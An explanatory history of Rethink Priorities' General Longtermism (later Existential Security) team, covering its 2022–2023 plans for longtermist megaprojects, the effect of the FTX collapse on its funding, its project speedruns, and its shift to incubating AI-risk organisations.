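# Rethink Priorities' General Longtermism team: its public reviews and strategy posts, 2022–2023

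## The team, its first plan and the money it counted on

The General Longtermism team was about five people at Rethink Priorities, a research nonprofit in the effective altruism movement, whose members try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with limited money and time. The team began work in January 2022. Its job was to find and start projects that would reduce existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. It was renamed the Existential Security team in spring 2023 and moved away from launching new organisations at the end of that year.

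Its two leaders published three main accounts of the work on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Linch Zhang, who led the team in 2022, wrote *What Rethink Priorities General Longtermism Team Did in 2022*, which appeared on 14 December of that year, about a month after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founders were among the movement's largest donors. Ben Snodin took over in 2023 and was the main author of *The Rethink Priorities Existential Security Team's Strategy for 2023*, dated 8 May. On 19 December 2023 he added Snodin's *Incubating AI x-risk projects*, a set of reflections in his own name, whose opinions he described as "fairly low confidence and low resilience". (He has since changed his name, and the two later posts now stand under Benedict Bruckamp on the forum.)

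This team of five merits attention mainly because of when it worked. Zhang drew up his plan when donors seemed to have more money than they could spend well. Snodin's two posts date from after much of that money had gone, when the team was attempting much the same work. Together, the posts record what the team planned, spent and produced, and why it stopped. But they are self-reports, and Zhang wrote his chiefly for potential employees, funders and collaborators. He also described the work without judging it, leaving that to readers. The posts are therefore better evidence of the team's plans and costs than of how much good it did.

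### Rethink Priorities in 2022

Rethink Priorities was founded in 2018 and grew quickly. Rethink Priorities (2021) reported 28 staff and expected to spend about $2.1 million that year. A year later, Rethink Priorities (2022) reported 58 permanent staff, 32 of them hired during 2022, and spending of about $7.5 million. Animal welfare and longtermism each took 36% of research time, global health and development took 17%, and surveys and research on the effective altruism movement took about a tenth.

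Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022*, from the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, gives a stronger version, roughly that the most cost-effective ways to do good involve influencing the very far future, thousands or even millions of years ahead. A Rethink Priorities staff list from November 2021 has only two people under longtermism, Michael Aird and Linch Zhang. By November 2022 the longtermism department had 19 people, including temporary fellows and contractors, split between an AI governance and strategy team and Zhang's team, which covered everything else.

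The organisation was also changing what it did. For most of its history it had tried to do good indirectly, by helping grantmakers and charities make better decisions. Its leaders came to think that a lack of research was often not the main obstacle. Rethink Priorities reported that for some of the most promising opportunities, no organisation existed that could absorb the money. This was a reason to incubate new organisations, which means helping them start by supplying an idea, founders, seed money or support.

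Fiscal sponsorship is a cheaper kind of help, in which an established nonprofit legally houses a project and handles its money for a fee. The project can then hire people and receive grants without first becoming a charity. Rethink Priorities says that in its version, founders keep control of decisions while it provides operational support, oversees the finances and shares its tax-exempt status. It set up a Special Projects team to do this work in mid-2022, and later wrote in a job notice that the purpose was to support megaprojects, most of them longtermist.

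### Why megaprojects appealed

The word had become popular the summer before. In *Is effective altruism growing?* (2021), Benjamin Todd, who ran the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, estimated that donors had committed about $46 billion to the movement's causes. The movement was giving away about $420 million a year, or roughly 1% of the total, while the median view at a 2020 gathering of its leaders had been that 3% would be right. Todd called the surplus a funding overhang and illustrated it with figures he described as "semi-made-up". In his example, the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people in 2015, and donors employed 30% of those people at $100,000 each. Wages came to $75 million a year, but the fund could yield $200 million a year indefinitely, which left $125 million a year unspent. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the unspent income rose to $775 million a year.

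In a Twitter thread on 5 August 2021, Todd wrote that most projects in the effective altruism movement could use up to about $10 million a year, and that the movement now needed some that could use $100 million. In *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, Todd (2021) argued that three such projects would achieve more than ten medium-sized ones even if each dollar did a third less good. At two-thirds effectiveness, the three projects' $300 million would do as much good as $200 million at full effectiveness, twice as much as the $100 million used by the ten.

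Zhang's colleague Aird posted a more careful version on the forum. It grew into a longer post in January 2022, *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, which acknowledges conversations with Zhang. On this view, a megaproject is defined by the large amount of resources it uses, which nobody should value for its own sake, so a small project with the same effect is better. But many worthwhile projects are expensive, and people trained to look for bargains had neglected them. Running a large project also teaches skills that are useful for the next one.

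One commenter on the post illustrated the argument with an example. A movement has $2 billion and can always buy units of good at a fixed price of $2,000 each. It can also fund two more cost-effective projects, once each. The small one produces 1,000 units for $100,000, and the large one produces 200,000 units for $100 million. For $200,000, researchers will find a second project of either kind. The small project is five times as cost-effective, at $100 a unit against $500, but a second large project would add 150,000 units over what the same money would buy at the fixed price, while a second small one would add only 950. (The commenter's total for the large option is about 50,000 units too high, but correcting it doesn't change the ranking.) Size alone doesn't make a project worth funding. A third project in the example produces 300,000 units for $1 billion, which is worse than the fixed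 price, so the movement shouldn't fund it.

The example depends on the $2 billion. A movement with half a million dollars cannot fund the large project, and its researchers should look for more small ones. The case for megaprojects therefore always depended on how much money there was, and Todd's estimate of $46 billion was uncertain. He thought it could easily be off by $10 billion. It included $16.5 billion, more than a third of the total, from the founders of FTX, who were then giving only millions a year. Todd warned that the value of FTX could easily fall 80%, and that the price would probably crash if the founders tried to sell much of their stake.

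There were other doubts too. One forum reply to Todd, *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, argued the point in its title, and research and advocacy were much of what longtermists did. Todd had conceded that finding people to run such projects might first require a bigger pipeline of smaller ones. In *EA megaprojects continued*, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues collected ideas ranging from an effective altruist university to buying a coal mine and leaving the coal in the ground, so that survivors of a catastrophe could use it to restart industry. They wrote that the main bottleneck for a very large think tank might be a lack of trusted, senior people, more than a lack of money. One of the five contributors, Max Räuker, joined Zhang's team soon afterwards.

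### The first plan

The team aimed for larger projects than Todd had. The EA Forum defines a megaproject as one that uses at least $100 million a year. The team's expression-of-interest form, which Zhang quotes in his review, defines a longtermist megaproject as one that would use several hundred million dollars a year and that the team believes has a fair chance of substantially reducing existential risk. A single project using $200 million a year would have used nearly half of what Todd thought the entire movement gave annually, and more than 25 times what Rethink Priorities spent in 2022. The definition makes sense only if one assumes that committed money would soon be given out much faster.

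The team's first aim was to get such projects created sooner and better. Members would imagine what the world should have in place 5 to 20 years on, decide which of these visions mattered most, and trace each one back to something a person could do now, such as recommending a grant, leading further research or incubating a small organisation with room to grow. They also meant to spot people suited to longtermist work and help them test their fit.

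Zhang lists three routes from an idea to an organisation. The main one was project-first. The team would look for ideas that seemed good in the abstract, assuming an ideal founder was available, then use feasibility studies to cut the list to between five and ten. It would then try to recruit founders and choose the best pairings. In the founder-first route, which was secondary, the team would list the excellent founders it already knew, match each with a promising project, and compare the results with those of the first route. The other secondary route was to find organisations that other people had already created and give them operational support. Zhang calls this the "incubation approach", which is confusing because most people think of incubation as creating something new.

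Choosing a project before finding a founder suited a team of researchers, whose advantage, Snodin later wrote, probably lay in investigating ideas. The weakness of this approach is that it assumes an ideal founder. In the strategy for 2023, Snodin allows that the match between founder and project may matter as much as the choice of project, because a better idea can achieve nothing or do harm if the wrong person carries it out. A team that chooses the project first learns whether a suitable founder exists only after it has done the research.

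The second aim was strategic clarity, or working out which intermediate goals people trying to improve the long-run future should pursue. Snodin later used "strategic clarity research" more broadly, for research on any such high-level question, including what kind of movement effective altruism ought to be. Strategic clarity ranked below megaprojects in the plan, although one could argue that it logically comes first, because anyone about to spend hundreds of millions a year on a goal would want to know it was the right one.

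### The people

Zhang had been at Rethink Priorities since October 2020, after working on Covid-19 forecasting and as a programmer at Google and Impossible Foods. Snodin and Renan Araujo joined him in February 2022. Snodin had a doctorate from Oxford and had worked as a quantitative analyst in finance, then as a researcher at the university's Future of Humanity Institute. Araujo had trained in law in Brazil and in criminal justice policy in London. Räuker also joined that month, as a research fellow, and left in May to work on AI governance. Marie Buhl, who had just finished a degree in philosophy, politics and economics, became a research assistant in August. Emma Williamson, Joe O'Brien and Jam Kraprayoon, who had worked on public sector reform at the Asian Productivity Organization, joined as fellows in September.

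Averaged over the year, this came to the work of about five full-time people (five full-time equivalents, or FTE), at a cost of roughly $721,000 up to the end of November. The biographies in Rethink Priorities' *Existential Security Incubation* and in the posts show able generalists, but none lists having built an organisation on anything like the planned scale.

Zhang gave up managing the team in early 2023. In a comment under Snodin's strategy, he explained that he had never really wanted to be a manager and had taken the job because he thought the movement was short of managers. Health problems and other personal matters had since left him less time for it. He continued his own research, and from mid-May Snodin, Araujo, Buhl and Kraprayoon made up the full-time team. The team also took its new name that spring. Existential security is a state in which existential risk is low and stays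 low. The EA Forum's *Existential security* entry takes the term from Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020).

### FTX and the Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried, the best-known advocate of effective altruism, founded and ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. He and other FTX executives supplied most of the money for the FTX Foundation, whose Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in 2022 and hoped to reach $1 billion. In November customers began to doubt that the exchange had enough capital and tried to withdraw billions of dollars. Beaty and Gamboa (2022) report in the Associated Press article *Facebook co-founder blames Sam Bankman-Fried's 'effective altruism' mindset for FTX troubles* that the Future Fund's leaders resigned on 10 November and warned grantees that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its commitments. The next day FTX, its sister hedge fund Alameda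 Research and dozens of affiliated companies sought bankruptcy protection in Delaware. Bankman-Fried resigned, and almost nothing remained of his fortune, which estimates had put at $24 billion earlier in the year.

On 23 November, Wildeford, Davis and colleagues disclosed in *Rethink Priorities' Leadership Statement on the FTX situation* that in August staff had rehearsed the loss of FTX money as one of their regular crisis exercises, because the funding was large and cryptocurrency ventures often fail. Rethink Priorities had also always treated promised cryptocurrency donations as less reliable than others in its forecasts. The statement names General Longtermism as one of three teams whose strategies were "partly based on the existence of FTX funding", both for Rethink Priorities and for others in the movement.

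The second kind of dependence was more serious for Zhang's team. The team had enough money from other sources to pay its staff until the end of 2023, but each project it hoped to start would need a donor able to give hundreds of millions of dollars a year, and there had never been many such donors.

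## The 2022 review: how projects were chosen and what was started

Between January and the end of November 2022, Zhang's team put in 54.5 FTE-months of research work. Of the $721,000 that this cost, $542,000 was direct spending, mostly pay, and $179,000 was operations overhead, according to Zhang's review for Rethink Priorities. The total comes to roughly $159,000 for each full-time person per year. (The months include some of the executive team's time, so this is not quite the price of a researcher.)

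Zhang listed "outputs and outcomes" and avoided the word "impact". He expected almost all of the work's potential benefits to come after 2022, and only if the team or others did a lot more.

### From a few hundred ideas to thirteen speedruns

The team's main plan was to choose a project and then look for someone to run it, so it needed a way to choose. Zhang describes the process as "pretty iterative and messy" and gives a tidied version. The team gathered a few hundred ideas by collecting existing lists, interviewing experts and adding some ideas of its own. It then removed duplicates and ideas that were too vague, clearly low in impact or hard to scale, which left slightly more than 100.

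The team scored these ideas with a weighted factor model, a table that rates each idea on several criteria and adds the ratings using fixed weights. The criteria were impact at scale, tractability, downside risk, cost and the team's own comparative advantage. Buhl and Araujo did most of the scoring, quickly. The team then looked more closely at ideas with high scores, ideas whose scores varied a lot between people, and some that seemed interesting. Disputed ideas are worth a closer look because a few hours of research can easily change the verdict on them. Zhang found the model hard to do well, and responsibility for it changed twice. By the time he thought it was nearly good enough for outsiders to use, the collapse of FTX had made it less useful to them.

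The next step was the speedrun, a 10-to-15-hour investigation of one idea. Buhl explains in *Scalable longtermist projects*, her introduction to the series, that junior researchers wrote all the speedruns in their first few months on the team, without expertise in the subjects. The team preferred an adequate sense of many projects to a good sense of a few, and it also wanted to train its new staff. It had planned at least 20 speedruns and had finished 13 when FTX collapsed and it stopped to reconsider.

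It chose three for publication. A commenter on Zhang's review had asked the team to name all the topics anyway, since readers would see a skewed sample if the unpromising ones never came out. Zhang agreed, and Buhl published a list with her reasons. Twelve of the thirteen topics were:

| Topic | Published, or reason for withholding |
|---|---|
| Prizes for AI alignment research | Published |
| Better protective equipment for pandemics | Published |
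| Scaling up food production in a nuclear winter | Published |
| Ranking of all the AI projects on the team's list | Too time-consuming to publish |
| An AI ethics organisation | Too time-consuming to publish |
| A hub for AI safety or AI governance | Too time-consuming to publish |
| Manuals for restarting civilisation | Too time-consuming to publish |
| Programmes for testing and training new researchers | Too time-consuming, and mainly of internal use |
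| Coordinating the biosecurity community | Mainly of internal use |
| An AI auditing organisation | Not public |
| An AI whistleblowing organisation | Not public |
| Support for independent researchers | Became a larger project |

A speedrun could take a long time to publish because it contained potentially dangerous information, made claims that readers might easily misunderstand, or was still very rough. Buhl says the team ignored how promising a project looked when deciding what to publish, so the three public speedruns are not its favourites.

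Half of these topics concern AI, and few of them could have used several hundred million dollars a year. Zhang acknowledges that the team had moved towards smaller, "somewhat scalable" projects before the crash, partly because it found cost-effective small projects much more easily than large ones.

Buhl's two speedruns show how the team judged ideas. She estimated the cost of reducing existential risk by one basis point (0.01 percentage points). In *Speedrun*, Buhl (2023) estimated $27 million for protective equipment, with a 70% confidence interval from $1.8 million to $260 million. Her estimate for pilots of emergency food production, which Rethink Priorities published in the same series, was $260 million, with an interval from $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. The team's rough limit was $500 million per basis point, with a stricter one of $100 million. The equipment estimate met both limits,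 while the food estimate met only the looser one.

Buhl placed little weight on either number. The estimate for equipment depended on a figure from the forum post that proposed the idea, and two inputs to the food estimate were her own intuitions. She also advised the team not to incubate either project, mainly because people with more expertise were already working on both. Comparative advantage had been one of the criteria in the scoring table, yet both ideas had scored well enough to get a speedrun. This can happen when a model adds up ratings, because a high rating for impact can offset a low one for fit. If the team was going to turn down any project that others were better placed to run, it would probably have saved time by removing those projects before scoring the rest.

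### A billion-dollar prize

Joe O'Brien's speedrun for Rethink Priorities considered a heavily advertised contest in AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the aims people intend. The contest would pay tens of millions of dollars or more to anyone who solved an important open question in the field. O'Brien used around $1 billion as his upper bound because FTX's Future Fund had been discussing a prize of that size.

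O'Brien measured the benefit of an alignment prize in hours of research, starting from the Millennium Prizes. The Clay Mathematics Institute announced these in 2000, offering $1 million for each of seven mathematical problems. He took an existing estimate that people had spent a million hours on one of them, P versus NP, and multiplied it by seven to get 7 million hours over about 20 years. He guessed that a reasonably well-run alignment prize would be 1/40 as attractive, which gives 175,000 hours. He estimated all the work ever done on AI safety at about 1,560 person-years, or 3.1 million hours, so the prize would add 5–6% to that total.

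At $1 billion, those hours cost about $5,700 each. O'Brien doubted that a $100 million prize would attract far fewer entries, and if it attracted just as many, each hour would cost about $570. That is about seven times the cost of an hour from Zhang's team, which was about $80, assuming O'Brien's 2,000-hour working year. O'Brien suggested that very large salaries for alignment researchers might be a better use of the money.

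He had two replies to the worry about cost. A famous prize might attract brilliant people from other fields, whose hours would be worth more. And if someone solved a question that was really worth a billion dollars, then a billion dollars was a fair price. The second reply is true by assumption, and it doesn't help anyone find such a question. O'Brien thought the lack of one was the main obstacle. (The cost per hour also assumes that somebody wins. If nobody does, the sponsor keeps the prize money, but O'Brien expected that this would hurt the field's reputation.)

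The result depends most on the guess of 1/40, for which O'Brien offers no evidence. Halving that guess doubles the cost per hour. He gave a 5% chance that the prize would be a quarter as attractive as the Millennium Prizes. In that case, $1 billion would buy 1.75 million hours at $570 each, more than half as much work as the field had done so far.

The starting figure of 7 million hours is also doubtful. Oliver Zhang, whom O'Brien had consulted, objected that the Millennium Prizes benefit from their high standing among academics, which a new alignment contest would lack. O'Brien agreed that this lowered his assessment somewhat and that it would have been better to start from existing prizes in alignment or machine learning, but he didn't change his numbers. Some of the seven problems had also been famous for decades before anyone offered a million dollars for them, so mathematicians would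 have spent many of those hours on them without the prize. Overall, O'Brien was "mildly excited" about the project, and only if somebody ran it especially well.

### Condor Camp and Pathfinder

Work on the two organisations that team members founded in 2022 began before the speedruns, so neither came out of them. Snodin was working on EA Pathfinder from April, and Araujo's Condor Camp held its first workshop in the summer. FTX collapsed before the team could take any idea through its full selection process, so nobody knows whether the process would have found better projects.

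Condor Camp looked for talented students in Brazil and tried to interest them in longtermist work. Its pilot brought 13 of them to Cusco, Peru. Zhang's review describes a 10-day workshop but dates it from 29 July to 3 August, which is six days. One of the dates is probably wrong, since *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022), a newsletter, had also listed it as a 10-day programme that July. According to Zhang, participants went on to found Brazil's first effective altruism university group, at the University of São Paulo, and the country's first university AI safety group.

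The camp continued after the team's role in it ended. After about a year Carmen Medina replaced Araujo as director, and Rethink Priorities remained the camp's fiscal sponsor. Open Philanthropy's *Condor Camp* (2023) records a $301,197 grant from that foundation, one of the movement's largest funders. Good Ventures' *Condor Camp* (2024) records a second grant, of $652,465. Together the two grants exceed what Zhang's team spent in the first eleven months of 2022.

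The camp also narrowed its subject to AI safety. Condor Camp's *AI Safety Camp South Africa*, an appeal for funds, reports that 32% of alumni from three camps for Brazilian students had shifted towards careers in AI safety and 23% had done some research in the field, but only 4% held a position in it. Of the participants in the latest of these camps, 82% thought they would have been unlikely to achieve similar outcomes without it. These figures come from the camp's own surveys, and 30% of the people it contacted for follow-ups did not reply. The South African camp took place in November 2024 with 24 participants and cost about $61,000, or $2,500 per participant. A third of the participants later applied for entry-level positions, and two (8%) reached the later stages of selection.

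*Latin America in search of its stake in AI safety*, a 2026 survey, describes Condor Camp as one of the region's two best-known programmes for bringing people into AI safety. Both have since closed. The survey's author concludes that there was enough interest to start such programmes, but that the field was too thin to keep them going. Condor Camp did quite well for a project whose pilot had 13 students. Its alumni may still prove important, but the published figures mostly cover what they intended to do and what they applied for.

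EA Pathfinder advised professionals who had at least five years of experience and wanted to do more good with their careers. Snodin founded it with Claire Boine, and it took up most of his time until September, when he stepped back for personal reasons. At the team's average cost, six months of one person's time comes to about $80,000. Pathfinder offered participants up to five advising sessions, as well as coaching, mentorship on research projects and help with meeting employers. By the end of 2022 it had served or was serving 110 people, and it aimed to add 166 in 2023. Zhang says it was monitoring its impact but gives no results, so the 110 participants are evidence of demand for the service and little else. Pathfinder later changed its name to Successif.

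### The search for founders

Zhang also looked for people outside the team to lead projects he already favoured. For several years he had been interested in civilisational shelters, refuges where some people could survive a global catastrophe and later rebuild. In 2022 he wrote private planning documents, reviewed other people's, and looked for someone to lead a full project. He recommended a grant for an architect in training, who then helped organise SHELTER Weekend, a gathering on the subject. He recommended another for an experienced engineer who wanted to find out whether the work suited him.

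Neither grant produced a leader for the main project. Zhang judged that work on shelters and related projects had made "noticeably less progress" than he had hoped or expected. He was unsure whether the movement lacked people with the right experience, he had spent too little time searching, or he was overestimating how hard the project was. By December he no longer thought the movement should pay to build shelters, because he expected advanced AI fairly soon and donors had much less money. He still saw value in preparatory research. He thought some cheaper projects might be worth their cost, but he rated his own efforts to start them as "mediocre-to-poor" and did not expect to do much more.

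The search went better for an early-warning centre, a small forecasting group that would watch for signs of events that could change humanity's prospects and alert people in time to respond. Zhang proposed it on the forum in March 2022. Alex D, who had worked in epidemiology and in intelligence on epidemics and cyber threats, replied enthusiastically, and the two began meeting weekly. By December they had a provisional name, Farpoint, and a plan for Alex to run it with some advice from Zhang, but were still looking for money. Zhang tentatively counted it as a success for founder search but wondered whether anyone could repeat it, with reason, since Alex had come forward after reading a forum post. Zhang reports that "nothing very interesting" came of his attempt to build a general system for matching founders to projects.

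### Research that needed someone to act on it

Kraprayoon's work on clean indoor air went further than most of the team's research. He studied whether to widely install equipment that kills airborne pathogens, especially lamps that emit germicidal ultraviolet light, a short-wave ultraviolet that damages the genetic material of viruses and bacteria. He found the case fairly convincing. With the advocacy group 1Day Sooner, he produced a report for funders on indoor air and catastrophic pandemics and submitted a comment to the US Environmental Protection Agency. He also worked with Rethink Priorities' survey team to study what Americans thought of the technology. He later posted on the forum about the report and public support for the lamps. A co-author announced a revised version of the report in a comment under *First clean water, now clean air*, a forum post that had praised the report. Existing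 funders and officials could act on this work without a new organisation.

In April 2022, Räuker researched recruitment for AI safety by looking at how people enter the field, and he identified two ideas that seemed ready for a trial. He then left the team, and by December nobody had taken them up, although Zhang remained fairly excited about them. Buhl was studying two ways to support independent researchers: an open-ended fellowship for people exploring a new direction, and an organisation that would give grant-funded researchers an institutional home. She thought the area was promising. At the end of the year she was still discussing it with people it would affect, and she invited possible founders to get in touch.

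Snodin's first task on the team was to finish a study of advanced nanotechnology and its risks, which he had begun at the Future of Humanity Institute. He published his conclusions, and he and Buhl compiled a database of resources for anyone who wanted to continue the work.

### Founding the Special Projects team

Zhang also takes a little credit for the Special Projects team. He describes his main contribution as "just saying that such a team should be created", and credits the executives and the team's own staff with the rest. Carolyn Footitt led the team at first, with two associates. When Rethink Priorities announced the programme, it divided the work into internal projects that it was incubating and outside projects that it sponsored for a fee. The internal projects included Condor Camp, Pathfinder, an AI strategy retreat, the research-review platform Unjournal, and a study of how to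 promote effective giving. The outside projects included Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, although Rethink Priorities had helped to launch it.

The sponsorship side grew, and by November 2023 the Special Projects team had five full-time staff, according to *Seeking Expressions of Interest for Special Projects Next Year* (Greig and Fargo, 2023). It sponsored seven projects that year, including Epoch, Condor Camp, the AI safety group Apollo Research and the Existential Risk Alliance (ERA), which ran a summer research fellowship in Cambridge. Epoch's Jaime Sevilla said the team had saved his group hundreds of hours of operations work.

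On its later incubation page, Rethink Priorities claimed a record of "launching and/or supporting" successful projects and gave Condor Camp, Successif, Epoch and ERA as examples. Zhang's team had originated only the first two. Other people conceived and ran Epoch and ERA, while Rethink Priorities handled their hiring, payroll and legal status. That help was useful, but it is poor evidence that a team of researchers could pick an idea, find a founder and start an organisation.

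## How the strategy changed after the FTX collapse

After FTX collapsed, Zhang's team could still pay its staff, but its feasibility studies for megaprojects lost much of their value because hardly any donors could now fund the projects.

In his review for Rethink Priorities, Zhang guessed that the funds available to effective altruism had "roughly halved twice" since the start of the year, though he said he had not evaluated the estimate rigorously. Technology shares, the source of much of the movement's money outside FTX, had dropped during 2022, and then FTX failed. He concluded that building megaprojects should be a lower priority, except perhaps for a few of the best, and that research into them was less valuable too. He used a similar guess to argue against building shelters, adding that he had not talked to large funders or done any detailed modelling.

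### How far the money fell

Other figures suggest that Zhang slightly overstated the fall. *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding* (NunoSempere, 2022) put the movement's money at close to $50 billion at its peak, nearly all of it belonging to Bankman-Fried and to Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune supports Open Philanthropy. At the start of the week in which FTX failed, Bloomberg valued Bankman-Fried's fortune at $15.6 billion. Moskovitz indicated later that month that he had about $14 billion, including money already in foundations. On these numbers, the two fortunes fell from about $50 billion to $30 billion before the crash and to $14 billion after it. Only the second drop was a full halving, and the total fall was about 70%, compared with Zhang's 75%.

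Ryan Carey gave a lower estimate in the comments under a forum post by Young, NunoSempere and colleagues (2022), *FTX Crisis. What we know and some forecasts on what will happen*. He first thought the community's wealth was down about 70%, and Todd roughly agreed. On 20 November, after Moskovitz's correction, Carey changed this to 55%. He was probably counting from Todd's total for 2021, before the FTX fortune reached its peak, so his figure and Zhang's are not strictly comparable. Open Philanthropy later reported that its available assets had fallen by half and then regained half of that loss.

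For anyone hoping to start a project, annual grants mattered more than donors' fortunes, and grants did not fall in the same way. Open Philanthropy (2023) recommended over $650 million in grants in 2022, up from roughly $400 million the year before. But its head, Holden Karnofsky, said on 10 November that if FTX's foundation stopped giving, many more projects would compete for Open Philanthropy's money and it would have to fund a smaller share of them. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist commitments while it worked out a stricter standard. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, it estimated that 40–70% of its grantmaking over the previous 18 months would have met the new standard. It expected its total longtermist funding to stay level or rise.

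A good small project could therefore still find money, although it had to be better than before. A project using $200 million a year would have been much harder to fund, because it would have needed nearly a third of all the money Open Philanthropy recommended in 2022 across all causes.

After FTX collapsed, Wildeford and colleagues mostly paused further hiring for the General Longtermism team. Rethink Priorities' lawyers looked into clawbacks, which are legal demands to return money that a bankrupt donor has already given. In its plans for 2023, Rethink Priorities wrote that some of its most promising new projects would have to wait until it found new funders.

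### Whether FTX ended the megaproject plan

Snodin says in the strategy he wrote for Rethink Priorities that the team moved away from megaprojects because of what happened to funding after the FTX collapse. But Zhang says the team's turn to smaller, easier-to-find projects came before the collapse and independently of it, and that some members preferred such projects. According to Zhang, the team had also received criticism of the "megaproject" framing in the months before the collapse, for reasons unrelated to funding. Zhang doesn't say who made the criticism or what the objection was.

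Zhang wrote this a month after FTX collapsed, when it was convenient to say that the team had already been moving away from expensive projects. But the team's work in 2022 supports the claim. Condor Camp and Pathfinder were both small, and so were most of the ideas in the speedruns. Snodin agrees that most of the ideas the team liked best were not really "mega". Some could have grown a great deal, but most seemed likely to do a lot of good even at a small scale.

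The original plan allowed projects to start small as long as they could grow later. The FTX collapse removed the money for that growth. Zhang then thought that any work on new projects should explicitly favour small, highly cost-effective ones over those that could absorb a lot of money. The team also lowered its own ambitions. Snodin describes it as "maximally ambitious" and very keen to expand in 2022, but he expected slower growth in 2023.

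Zhang also lost a way to direct money to projects himself. Separately from his job, he was a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes longtermist grants, and a regranter for FTX's Future Fund. Regranters were people outside the Future Fund whom it had chosen to recommend grants. It had asked them not to identify themselves, originally to avoid problems of status and conflicts of interest. As a regranter, Zhang recommended 16 grants to 10 individuals and groups. He was proud of the grants and thought they had made valuable work possible, but after the collapse he considered their moral and legal status "very uncertain". He apologised for the disruption to the recipients' work and lives, and tried to contact all of them to offer help.

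This work was never central to the team's strategy, and Zhang expected to do less of it in 2023.

### The choice in the winter of 2022–23

In December Zhang saw two leading options. The team could keep researching new longtermist projects for entrepreneurs to start, or it could join Rethink Priorities' AI Governance and Strategy team and study how to make an AI catastrophe less likely. He thought it possible but unlikely that megaproject research would continue in a revised form.

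The team spent about three months on the question. According to Snodin, entrepreneurship was every member's first choice throughout. He explains that it could do a lot of good and that the effective altruism movement had badly neglected it. He adds that Rethink Priorities' strong operations staff might give the organisation an advantage over others, and that a second team doing something different from the existing AI team would make its longtermist work more varied.

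Only the fourth reason bears directly on the alternative, because a merger would have put all the longtermist staff on AI. It is a sensible reason for an organisation that doesn't know which kind of work is best, but it matters less to a donor, who can get variety by funding several organisations. The argument from operations is also weaker than it looks, because good operations staff can handle payroll and legal status for a new project, but Zhang's main difficulty in 2022 was finding people to lead one. Snodin acknowledged that the team lacked experience in launching projects, and planned to spend much of its early effort getting advice from people who had it.

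The team had considered hiring people with some of that experience. In February 2023 Rethink Priorities (2023) invited expressions of interest from people who could lead or co-lead a "Longtermist Incubator". They would run a pilot for 6 to 12 months, working at least 20 hours a week. Candidates needed two or more years of experience leading an incubator, a start-up or other projects that could grow. The team had not settled on a format or committed to hiring anyone, and it expected a shortage of experienced leaders to be a key obstacle. By May its plan relied on four of its own researchers and included no outside incubator lead.

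### The strategy of May 2023

The strategy appeared under the team's new name, which Snodin thought was slightly more descriptive than the old one and closer to the team's real focus. Zhang, who had never really wanted to manage, had moved to research on strategic clarity. He still believed the team could pursue important projects, but he didn't think he was an unusually good fit for managing, and said it "certainly did not make me happy".

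The plan ran from April to October and divided the other members' time into three parts.

Longtermist entrepreneurship took 65%. The team would improve its scoring table, rank a new list of ideas, develop the best into plans detailed enough for a founder to use, then find founders and support them. It would try three ways of doing this:

- **Project-first.** Mike McCormick, who was organising a group of entrepreneurs and executives interested in longtermist projects, lacked detailed ideas to give them. He tentatively planned a meeting for July or August. The team would write five proposals by the end of June to present there, and would show them to other possible founders too.
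- **Founder-first.** The team would give this route only a little time.
- **Founders in residence.** Rethink Priorities would employ one or two people for 3 to 12 months while they explored ideas and chose a project to start.

Snodin had the most doubts about the third experiment. A salary would make it safer to leave another job, and founders who had chosen their own project might care more about it. But the positions might attract good researchers who were poor entrepreneurs. Rethink Priorities would have to pay founders and provide operational support before any project existed, and it would lend its name to people free to pursue whatever they thought worthwhile. Its vetting could also miss someone who would harm the organisation's culture. Shorter contracts and lower pay would reduce these problems but make the offer less attractive to the people it was meant for.

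Later that year Rethink Priorities (2023) asked for money on the funding site Manifund to employ one founder for 12 months. One commenter, Austin Chen, was interested but doubted the model. He had met a few founders in residence, mostly at venture capital firms, and knew of no breakout technology company that had started this way. Snodin replied that longtermist projects might differ from commercial ones and that the team would learn more from a trial than from further theorising, but the team never ran the trial.

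Strategic clarity research took another 25% of the time, mostly from August, when Buhl and Araujo would switch to it. They would start with questions about the effective altruism movement, such as how cautious its members should be about growth and how to divide effort between causes. These questions had become more pressing since FTX collapsed. Zhang had suggested in December that the crash might expose weaknesses in the movement that were worth studying. Snodin saw a risk that a fairly junior team would do such research badly and make little progress.

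The last 10% was flexible time for projects that members were especially keen on or that suddenly became urgent. Snodin says much of the team's work in 2022 would have fitted this category, including the studies of indoor air and nanotechnology, Condor Camp, and Zhang's grantmaking. The planned change was therefore large.

The team aimed to produce five project memos at least as good as the published speedruns by the end of June, then one piece of strategic clarity research and one promising new project by the end of October. It also aimed to publish 11 pieces of research or project ideas by the end of the year, which could include the memos and the strategic research if they weren't sensitive. With three people until the middle of May and four afterwards, the entrepreneurship share comes to about 17 months of one person's work. At the team's average cost in 2022, that is roughly $230,000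 for one new project, excluding any funding for the project itself.

### The revision of June 2023

The strategy lasted five weeks. On 12 June, after a team retreat, Snodin added a notice to the post announcing that he, Araujo, Buhl and Kraprayoon would now work only on the incubator. They dropped strategic clarity research and the flexible time, and would help launch only AI projects in 2023. Zhang continued his separate research on strategic clarity.

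Snodin's main reason for the first change was that the incubator was a very ambitious plan for a small team. His reasons for choosing AI were that most of the promising projects found so far were about it, and that a narrower subject would let the team develop deeper knowledge and better contacts. Some AI projects had also become more feasible, which Snodin attributed in December to greater public awareness of the risks from AI.

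He expected readers to wonder why the plan had changed so soon. He explained that the team had begun drafting it in February and carrying it out in March, so the revision drew on two or three months of experience. The team was also trying something fairly new, and he thought its strategy was bound to change quickly.

None of these reasons concerns FTX. Its collapse helps explain why the team gave up on very large projects, but the narrowing to AI came from what the team learned in the spring and from events outside the movement. The revision also weakened one of the four arguments for choosing entrepreneurship. The team had stayed separate from its AI colleagues partly to add variety, but by June both groups were working on AI, although the team was trying to start organisations while its colleagues did research. Rethink Priorities' incubation page describes an even narrower focus on extreme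 AI risks, especially through US policy and the governance of AI laboratories.

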